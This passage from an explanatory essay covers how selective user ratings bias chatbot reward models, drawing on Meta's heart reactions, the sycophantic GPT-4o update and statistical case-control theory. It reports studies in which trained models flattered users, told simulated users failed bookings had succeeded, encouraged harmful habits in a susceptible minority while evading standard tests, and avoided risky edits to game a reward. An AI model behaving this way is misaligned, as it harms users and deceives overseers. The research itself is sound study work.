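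Medical researchers call the effect of consent on who takes part volunteer bias. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited about nine million people, and about 5.5% joined. The volunteers smoked less than the general population and had lower death rates. Chatbot companies mostly ask people to opt out, and many people leave default settings alone, so this step probably excludes a smaller share of users than recruitment for a health study does. Outsiders can't check this without published opt-out rates. Deciding later whether to rate an answer looks more like volunteering for a study, and at Google the uptake was far lower than 5.5%.

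### Finding feedback in conversations

Because ratings are rare, researchers have tried to extract feedback from what users type. This adds a risk of ascertainment bias, since software may recognise some people's reactions more reliably than others'.

The current form of this approach goes back to Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). One of the three read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats from a site where people try out models. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total, nine of them positive. The researchers then prompted an open model, Mixtral, to copy out any feedback and classify it. Of the 134 passages it returned, 58 were correct (43% precision), and it found 58% of the real feedback (its recall). It never confused praise with complaint. On the full collection,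 Mixtral reported feedback in about a third of conversations long enough to contain any, with roughly 15 complaints for every positive comment.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to check the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude and humour, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision. An earlier project had derived this checklist from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The method covers users who never rate an answer, but it looks for the kinds of remark found in rated conversations.

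Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also used WildChat in *WILDREWARD*. In a first sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, their classifier labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. For the full dataset, they used five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and instructed the classifier to choose the neutral middle level unless there was strong evidence for another. After some corrections, they dropped the neutral cases and kept about 186,000 answers.

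The table compares these results with the hand-labelled conversations of Liu and colleagues. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is unrelated to the response ratio κ.

| Study | Material | Share containing feedback | Software compared with human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS conversations | 77 of 223 (human readers) | Precision 43%, recall 58% |
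| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 WildChat conversations | At most 12.8% (software) | Kappa 0.69 for satisfaction, 0.50 for dissatisfaction |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 WildChat follow-up messages | 18% (software) | Accuracy "high" in a check of 200, no rate given |
| Liu and colleagues | Follow-up messages in 34 WildChat conversations | 165 of 179 (human readers) | Precision 61%, recall 36% (WildChat and LMSYS together) |

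Two of these rows describe follow-up messages from the same website, yet one share is five times the other, partly because the teams counted different things. Liu and colleagues included users who rephrased a request or asked for something missing, while Peng and colleagues looked for an explicit opinion. Their software may also have missed feedback that a person would notice.

The teams even disagree about whether some messages are positive or negative feedback. One LMSYS user asked a chatbot how it worked and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues count as negative feedback, although they thought the label debatable here. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of positive engagement. A reward model could therefore learn to rate the same answer as poor from one dataset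 and good from the other.

### Whose feedback the software gets wrong

Extracting feedback from the text of a conversation requires a second user message, and a third of conversations at Google had only one. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Long, frustrating sessions are therefore over-represented in any dataset counted by message.

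Topic also affects accuracy. Nam and colleagues found that their classifier often labelled pasted error messages as angry, which would make debugging look worse than other work. They fixed this by separating out the user's own words. Two of them then checked 50 messages from each category, and the classifier's labels matched theirs for 85% of negative messages, 69% of positive ones and 75% of neutral ones. The neutral figure matters most because about three quarters of all messages were labelled neutral. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, the classifier missed a reaction in nearly a fifth of all messages, more than twice the share in which it found one. This estimate is rough because they checked only 50 neutral messages.

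The most damaging known error concerns refusals. When a chatbot rightly declines a dangerous request, the user may complain, and a classifier will record the refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues used a model to find such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. They then trained a small reward model with and without the corrections. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which it scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 29% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a helpful answer from 97% to 72%. A small number of errors can have a large effect when nearly all of them concern the same kind of answer.

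Differences by language and politeness are plausible but poorly measured. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed non-English conversations before testing their method, so their accuracy figures don't apply to other languages. A checklist that counts gratitude as satisfaction could misclassify polite complaints. One user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which is both praise and a complaint that the answer stopped early. Suppose two groups of users are equally dissatisfied, and software catches 60% of complaints from the blunt group and 30% from the polite one. The polite group will appear half as dissatisfied, and the next model will learn less from that group's problems.

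Even a correctly detected complaint may come from a satisfied user. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) analysed two product surveys in which positive comments were a good sign of high satisfaction, but many satisfied customers also left negative comments, probably hoping someone would fix the problem.

### When users complain, and whether complaints help

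In Liu and colleagues' hand-labelled conversations, feedback became more common as a conversation went on, and most of it was negative. Refusals explained little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of answers in both WildChat and LMSYS and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among answers in general. Most people who complained did so because the answer didn't do what they wanted.

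In WildChat, where people mostly had real tasks, the prompts that led to praise were on average the clearest and most demanding. In LMSYS, where many people were testing models, such prompts were the poorest, partly because users were encouraging a model to break its safety rules. Praise can therefore be good evidence on one platform and harmful on another.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the complaint, and fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 rewrites of one kind or the other. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, a set of longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores for models trained on WildChat conversations:

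| Model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

With LMSYS conversations, using the complaints helped only one model on the short questions and again hurt both on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on specific failures may help with easy tasks but not hard ones, or that, because WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The second explanation fits the example of the user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training a model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe teaches it to add a condition that most people don't want.

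Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that complaints do help and that automated judges fail to detect the improvement. They had a model plant four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect, in each of 500 good answers, one at a time. The model also wrote feedback explaining how to fix each of the 2,000 faulty versions. The same model and a weaker one then revised these versions with or without the feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the stronger model and from 43% to 78% for the weaker one. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the stronger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the weaker one's from 26% to 53%. In a smaller test, merely saying that a problem existed raised the weaker model's rate from 49% to about 60%, which suggests that even a thumbs-down carries some usable information.

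They next asked a strong language model which revision was better, without showing it the feedback. When the stronger reviser worked on planted errors, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with it 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. In cases where only the feedback version had fixed the problem, the judge picked that version 55% of the time on planted errors and 34% on real complaints. Revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and the judge seems to have favored those changes.

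The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The evidence from real conversations is weaker because the software's labels for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes.

The reply plausibly explains one of Liu and colleagues' results, in which an automated scorer preferred the complaint-based rewrite 48% of the time when it saw the complaint but only 19% when it didn't. It is less convincing for the training results. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks with the same instructions, so a general bias against complaint-based answers should have lowered the scores on short questions too, but those mostly rose. The judge may be worse at spotting fixes in long answers, but neither paper tests that. Don-Yehiya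 and colleagues did no training. They showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to, and they expect the benefit to carry over to training, where the model must apply the lesson to other people's requests.

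## What has happened when models were trained on user feedback?

Several companies have trained deployed models on their users' reactions, and some of those models became too eager to please. Selection could explain this if the users who rate answers, or the moments when they rate them, are unusual. Another possible explanation is measurement error, where a recorded value differs from what it is meant to measure. This error would persist even if every user rated every answer.

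Suppose a tenant asks a model about her deposit, and her landlord may legally keep part of it. An accurate answer tells her so, and a flattering one tells her she is in the right. If the developer asks every user for a rating, and 70% are satisfied with the accurate answer and 80% with the flattering one, selection bias doesn't explain the difference. The ratings measure satisfaction correctly, but satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the advice was right.

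Now suppose 4,000 tenants see each answer and 3,000 of them are satisfied with it. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 2% of the time. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time after the accurate answer and 2% of the time after the flattering one. The accurate answer gets 30 thumbs up and 20 down (60% positive), and the flattering one gets 60 up and 20 down (75% positive). If every tenant rated the answers, both would be 75% positive.

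A developer could distinguish selection bias from flawed user judgment by asking a random sample of users to rate answers and having experts check the same answers. If flattering answers are no longer rated higher in the random sample, selection caused their advantage. If users still rate them higher but experts mark them down, the users' judgment is the problem. None of the companies discussed here has published such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

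### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot have to press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and they did so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave one as they said goodbye. A random sample of a million answers would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers oversampled answers with hearts to make up 10% of the training data. Oversampling inflates the reward model's scores, so only relative changes in them are comparable with the live rate of hearts.

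The reward model predicted hearts well. Given two later answers, one with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also took ten versions of the chatbot, none directly optimised for hearts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each version over the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between these averages and the changes in how often live users gave hearts was 0.95.

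They then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. One version was not trained on the heart score, and two others were trained with it weighted at 0.1 and 0.3. Each group sent at least a million prompts.

| | No heart score | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in average heart score | – | +18% | +33% |
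| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The smaller increase in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Both trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight kept saying goodbye.

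Selection probably explains much of the extra "bye", because whether users leave a heart depends on how readily they react as well as how satisfied they are. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. If 80% of ordinary answers satisfy users, goodbyes can satisfy them at most 1.25 times as often, so satisfied users must have been at least 1.6 times as likely to react to a goodbye as to an ordinary answer. Satisfaction alone could explain the doubling only if at most half of ordinary answers satisfied users.

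This calculation treats each heart as a rating of one message. But a user who hearts the last message may be expressing thanks for the whole conversation. That would be measurement error, because the goodbye would get credit for earlier answers. Meta could check by asking a random sample of users about individual messages. The A/B test can't show which interpretation is right, because it also counted hearts. Any change that made satisfied users more likely to react would have looked like an improvement in both training and the live test.

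Measurement error is the better explanation for the reward model's low scores for valid refusals. Someone who wants dangerous instructions would presumably rate a refusal poorly if asked, so collecting feedback on every response would not help. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on a separate safety score instead. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from false ones. Users had often given hearts to factual answers they seemed to think were correct, but they could not mark down errors they didn't notice.

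The cause of the fall in helpfulness is harder to identify. Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable, because training harder on one score leaves less room to improve the others.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

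According to OpenAI, the update combined the extra reward signal from thumbs ratings with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

OpenAI's standard tests before launch looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite these warnings because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

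*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with employees, reports that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. After OpenAI withdrew that version, its staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI could observe daily returns for everyone in the test, including people who never rate anything. If the new version had appealed only to people who rate responses, returns would probably not have risen. Many users therefore seem to have liked it, at least at first, which points to measurement error. Selection may still have made the problem worse if users who enjoyed flattery were also more likely to rate responses.

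After the launch, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained, but they had selected themselves too, so their complaints don't show that most users disliked the update. Flattery may also please people in a single answer but annoy them after a few days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But users' daily returns, a longer-term measure than clicks, also favoured the update.

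OpenAI also promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. This would help with measurement error. It planned to let interested users try some models early, but people who volunteer may differ from other users.

### When everybody gives a rating

Researchers can test whether people rate flattering answers higher even without selective feedback by asking every participant for a rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged one person to be in the wrong. They imagined being that person and read a randomly assigned answer that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, people discussed a real conflict from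 their own lives with a chatbot randomly set to be sycophantic or not.

Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality in both experiments, and they were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Their willingness to repair the conflict was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. These effects barely changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. This is strong evidence that measurement error alone can favour pleasing answers about personal disputes. The difference in quality ratings was modest, however, so selection could still increase it considerably.

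Results from existing preference datasets are more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly the answers in three datasets of human choices validated users' claims. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating answer minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

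| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally validating. Much of the remaining preference was for agreement with true claims, which is not a fault. The exception is Arena's +23.4, which reflects a preference for answers that supported moral claims that deserved a challenge. Arena's users choose when to vote, so this could be a selection effect. But Arena also differs from the other datasets in its prompts, its instructions and the models it compares, and any of these could be responsible.

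Ratings collected from every user would also miss harm that users don't notice. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations received an above-average share of thumbs-up when they showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret. The analysis included only users who chose to rate, so it can't rule out selection, but the contrast is consistent with people marking down only the harm they recognise.

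Automated judges can also be a source of sycophancy, separate from users' tastes and selective feedback. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as flattery, jargon or vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). For flattery, the reward models roughly matched people, but language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who finds sycophancy in a trained model should therefore check any automated judges as well as the users' ratings.

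A reward model doesn't have to reflect every preference in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into making users' judgements for them. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not substantially change the rate of this behaviour, whereas Claude's users had rated conversations of this kind above average.

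### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when feedback rewards harmful answers. They set up four situations: therapy-style conversations, bookings that fail, advice about risky behaviour, and political questions. Language models played the users and scored every conversation. In each round, the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations, then collected new conversations from the updated model.

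The model already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, to report failed bookings as successful, and to agree with extreme political views. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The descriptions of the first group included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group was just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else appropriately. It still learned to do this when the hints were removed. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's, so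 a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

Selective feedback can't explain these results, because every simulated conversation received a score. With real users, selection could make the problem worse. If susceptible users were ten times as likely as others to leave ratings, 2% of users would supply 17% of the ratings. But reducing their weight to 2% wouldn't solve the problem, since 2% was enough to cause it in the experiment. A model that can distinguish the two groups can behave differently with each and get high ratings from both.

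Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety data to the training set had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The researchers designed how the simulated users behaved, so the experiment doesn't show how common such feedback is. Later evidence suggests that some real users are susceptible and that models adjust to the person asking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate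 agreement by about seven percentage points. They didn't test whether training on user feedback had caused this, and no company has reported a deployed model that learned from ratings to target susceptible users.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor learns from what users do with its model's edits, so users' reluctance to click on ratings matters less than it does for a chatbot. Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained the Composer model on live feedback and report that users kept its edits 2.3% more often in an A/B test and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

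Composer's own behaviour introduced selection bias, most clearly through invalid commands, which Cursor at first discarded. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The feedback on the edits it made may have been accurate, but the data contained none on the edits it had avoided.

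Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. But user testing didn't help catch GPT-4o's flaws, which appealed to the users who tested it.

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, shows how a model can also improve its ratings by choosing when to act. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

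0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. After training with a more complex version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of coding. They benefited from fewer interruptions, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code.

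## When does selective feedback change what a reward model learns?

Whether selective feedback teaches a reward model to rank answers wrongly depends on how the response ratio κ varies from one answer to another. The feedback can make a product look far worse than it is and still teach the model which answers users prefer. It can also produce a believable average while leading the model to the wrong ranking.

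### The odds among rated answers

Take one prompt with one answer, x, and imagine many users receiving it. Bayes' rule gives the share of satisfied users among those who leave feedback:

P(Y = 1 | x, R = 1) = P(R = 1 | Y = 1, x) × P(Y = 1 | x) / P(R = 1 | x)

Putting Y = 0 into the formula gives the share of dissatisfied users. Dividing one share by the other cancels P(R = 1 | x) and leaves the odds, meaning the chance of satisfaction divided by the chance of dissatisfaction:

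odds among rated answers = true odds × P(R = 1 | Y = 1, x) / P(R = 1 | Y = 0, x) = true odds / κ(x)

The rated log-odds equal the true log-odds minus log κ(x). Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the same identity for data that a statistician has deliberately subsampled. A reward model trained on thumbs with the logistic loss estimates the rated log-odds, so with enough data its score approaches the true log-odds minus log κ(x). In the log with eight thumbs up and eight thumbs down, the true odds were 4 to 1 and κ was 4, so the rated odds were even.

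Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose ratings were 34% positive when its estimated true quality was 83%. If a single κ produced that gap, κ was about 9.5.

The formula does not depend on the overall amount of feedback. If an answer makes both satisfied and dissatisfied users ten times as likely to click, κ stays the same and the developer gets a more precise estimate. This holds only when the log contains both positive and negative feedback. Meta's heart model learns the probability of a heart, which is P(Y = 1 | x) × P(R = 1 | Y = 1, x) if only satisfied users leave one. It therefore rewards an answer for making satisfied users more likely to leave a heart, as the goodbyes probably did.

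Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, worked out which results remain valid under different patterns of missing medical data. Their cases translate to thumbs ratings as follows.

| What the chance of feedback depends on | κ | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer, but not the verdict | 1 everywhere | The scores themselves |
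| The verdict alone | Constant | The ranking of all answers |
| The verdict and the prompt | Varies by prompt | The ranking of answers to the same prompt |
| The verdict and the answer, as separate multipliers | Constant | The ranking of all answers |
| The verdict and the answer, in any other way | Varies by answer | Nothing is guaranteed |

Developers can't tell from the log which row applies to them. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate their method with 16,327 British flight crew, some of whom had no recorded body mass index. Death registers covered the crew, so the researchers could check whether people with missing records were more likely to die, and they found no sign that they were. A chatbot developer can't run that check, because the missing value is the outcome itself.

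### Constant κ and the case-control study

Suppose κ is 4 for every answer. Every score then falls by log 4, about 1.39, and the ranking of the answers stays the same. An answer that satisfies 90% of users gets 69% positive ratings, and one that satisfies 80% gets 50%. The true odds are 9 and 4, and the rated odds are 2.25 and 1, so the first answer's odds are 2.25 times the second's in both cases. A developer can therefore ignore κ when comparing answers, but needs it to work out how many users are satisfied.

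Epidemiologists deliberately select on the outcome in case-control studies. To study a rare cancer, they recruit most of the people who have it and a small fraction of those who don't, then compare the two groups' past exposures. In *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, Breslow and Day (1980) use Bayes' rule to show that this selection changes the intercept of a logistic regression but not the exposure coefficients. If the study includes a fraction π₁ of the people with the disease and π₀ of those without it, the intercept (the constant term in the log-odds) rises by log(π₁/π₀).

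That derivation treats each person's inclusion as a separate random event, but most studies fix the numbers of cases and controls in advance. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, proved that researchers can still analyse the data as if they had followed a cohort forward in time and get valid odds ratios and standard errors.

The method saves a lot of work when one outcome is rare. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset with 303,814 records, each covering a pair of countries in one year. Only 1,042 of those pairs were at war. A researcher can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then repair the intercept by subtracting

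ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the true share of positive cases and ȳ is their share in the sample. When Meta raised hearts from 0.1% of messages to 10% of its training data, it shifted the log-odds by ln(999/9), or about 4.71. A message to which the reward model gives a 50% chance of a heart therefore has a real chance of about 0.9%. Subtracting 4.71 undoes what Meta's engineers did to the sample, but it doesn't undo whatever made some satisfied users react and others not.

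Breslow and Day stress that sampling may depend on disease but not on exposure. In King and Zeng's example of how easily researchers break this rule, someone compares all the liver cancer patients in the local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients also differ in having sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so anything associated with seeing doctors will look like a cause of cancer.

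Even when κ is constant, the regression has to be able to represent the true relationship. In a fictitious example from Fithian and Hastie, eating oatmeal protects people with no family history of a disease and endangers the 10% who have one. A model that allows oatmeal only one effect gives an odds ratio for disease of about 4 when fitted to the full population, but 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people. The estimated effect reversed because the sampling changed how much weight the fit gave to each group.

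A reward model could make this mistake about jokes if users like them in small talk but hate them in legal advice. The danger is smaller than in a regression with two variables because large language models can represent such differences. However, a few thousand ratings may not be enough for a model to learn them. Bartlett and colleagues expect only small biases when a model is slightly wrong.

### When κ depends on the prompt

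People may complain more readily about some topics than others. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 80% of users who ask medical questions and 70% of those who ask for recipes. If κ is 4 for medicine and 1 for recipes, ratings will be 50% positive for medicine and 70% for recipes. A product manager relying on these ratings would prioritize improving the medical answers, even though they satisfy more users. A developer who trained the next model to imitate only answers scoring above 60% might discard nearly all the medical ones.

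This problem doesn't affect training that compares answers to the same prompt. The four answers that Meta's model wrote to a prompt would all lose the same log κ, so the best one would still rank first. Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations cover only this case, because they draw one κ for each topic and all the answers to a prompt share it. That suits their aim of estimating a product's average quality, but it leaves out the kind of selection most likely to mislead a reward model.

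In a long conversation, the prompt for a model's tenth message includes its previous nine, so the model helps shape the prompts it later answers. A model trained to maximise its score over the whole conversation could therefore raise that score by steering users towards subjects or moods in which they rarely complain. Comparing alternatives for the tenth message alone would avoid this.

### When κ depends on the answer

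Suppose users find it awkward to give a thumbs-down to a warm answer. When a tenant asks about her deposit, a curt answer satisfies 80% of people in her position, and a warm but vaguer one satisfies 75%, so the odds of satisfaction are 4 and 3. If dissatisfied users are four times as likely as satisfied users to rate the curt answer (κ = 4), but only twice as likely to rate the warm one (κ = 2), the odds of a positive rating are 4/4 = 1 for the curt answer and 3/2 = 1.5 for the warm one. The curt answer then gets 50% positive ratings and the warm one gets 60%, so the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher.

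A ranking reverses whenever the ratio of the two κs exceeds the ratio of the true odds. Here the true odds are 4 and 3, so a κ one and a half times as high for the curt answer would have reversed the ranking. Good answers to the same prompt often differ by only a few percentage points, so small differences in κ can reverse their ranking.

Further training makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Halving κ raises the score exactly as much as doubling the true odds of satisfaction, and it may be much easier. A model might lower κ by apologising in advance, flattering the user, or asking for a thumbs-up. These examples are guesses, as nobody seems to have published measurements of κ for different styles of answer.

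κ can also vary when every user follows the same rule, because satisfaction comes in degrees. Suppose 1% of satisfied users rate an answer, 2% of mildly disappointed ones do, and 10% of furious ones do. Two answers each fail 20% of users, but the failures of one are mildly disappointing (κ = 2) and those of the other are infuriating (κ = 10). Their ratings are 67% and 29% positive. A developer may be glad that the ratings penalise the infuriating answer more, but the size of the penalty depends on users' clicking habits, which nobody chose as a measure of harm.

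Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) studied the medical version of this problem in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*. Researchers often record depression as present or absent, but whether people return for an assessment may depend on how severe it is. The bias was generally small unless severity strongly affected who took part, and it grew when severity affected participation differently in different groups. In simulations of that case, the estimated effect of a mother's smoking on her child's depression (as a log odds ratio) was off by 7% when a fifth of the outcomes were missing and by 34% when four fifths were. Chatbot logs usually lack at least 98% of verdicts, a much larger share than those simulations covered.

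We can correct for selection that depends on the answer if we know κ(x). Fithian and Hastie create such selection to save computing time. They first fit a rough model, then keep each case with a probability equal to the rough model's error on it. In spam filtering, for example, this drops most of the obvious spam and keeps most of the messages the rough model misjudges. In the resulting sample, the two labels are about equally likely for nearly every case. Because Fithian and Hastie set the selection probabilities themselves, they can add the known shift back and recover the original odds. The variance is only twice what the full dataset would give, even if the sample is a tiny fraction of it. In a chatbot's feedback data, users' choices determine the selection probabilities and nobody records them, so κ(x) is unknown.

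### When the rankings are right but the choice is wrong

A developer may need to pick one default style for all users. Suppose a detailed style satisfies 80% of users on both coding and travel, while a terse style satisfies 95% on coding and 60% on travel. If the two topics are equally common, the detailed style has the higher average satisfaction rate, 80% compared with 77.5%.

Now let κ be 4 for every answer. The detailed style gets 50% positive ratings on both topics, and the terse style gets 83% on coding and 27% on travel. The ratings still rank the styles correctly within each topic, but the terse style now has the higher average, at 55% against 50%. This happens because a rate p becomes p / (p + κ(1 − p)). When κ is above 1, this formula widens differences between high rates and narrows differences between low ones. That favors styles that do very well on some tasks and badly on others,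 whereas a κ below 1 favors consistent styles.

A constant κ doesn't affect a comparison of average raw scores, which are log-odds, because it lowers both averages by the same amount. But higher average log-odds don't necessarily mean a larger share of satisfied users. In this example, the terse style has the higher average log-odds (1.67 against 1.39) even when every user gives a verdict. To maximise the share of satisfied users, a developer has to add log κ back to each score, convert the scores to probabilities, and then average them.

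The scale of the reward also matters when training penalizes a model for departing from its predecessor. Under the usual penalty, the best new model gives each answer with probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(reward/β), where π₀(a) is the old model's probability of giving that answer and β is the penalty's weight. Suppose the old model gave two answers equally often, one satisfying 90% of users and the other 80%, and β is 0.1. With true probabilities as rewards, the new model gives the better answer 73% of the time. With ratings distorted by a κ of 4, the gap between the rewards nearly doubles, and the new model gives the better answer 87% of the time. This is a larger shift toward the better answer than the developer intended, and it makes the model's answers less varied.

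### Skipped comparisons

When users choose between two answers, most of the trouble with prompts disappears, because both answers share one. But users can still decline to choose. Bayes' rule gives the odds that x₁ beats x₂ among the recorded votes:

recorded odds = true odds × P(vote | prefers x₁) / P(vote | prefers x₂)

Skipping doesn't bias the votes on a pair if people who prefer x₁ are as likely to vote as people who prefer x₂. In that case, people can skip nine pairs in ten because the answers are long or nearly identical, and the recorded odds for each pair will still be right. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, having fewer votes on some pairs only makes the reward estimates less precise. If it's wrong, the reward model will fit the pairs people tend to vote on more closely than the pairs they tend to skip.

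Votes can misrepresent what most users prefer when one side feels more strongly and so votes more often. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users mildly prefer a formal answer and 400 strongly prefer a casual one. If 5% of the first group and 10% of the second vote, the casual answer wins by 40 votes to 30.

The condition can also fail when nobody's preference affects whether they vote. Imagine 200 daily users, of whom 75% prefer terse answers and 10% vote, and 800 occasional users, of whom 30% prefer terse answers and 1% vote. Overall, 39% of users prefer terse answers, but terse answers get about 62% of the votes. A developer who knows how often each voter uses the product can correct for this by analyzing the two groups separately. The same problem applies to thumbs, because κ(x) describes the whole mix of users and can change from answer to answer just because people who rate more often have different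 tastes from everyone else.

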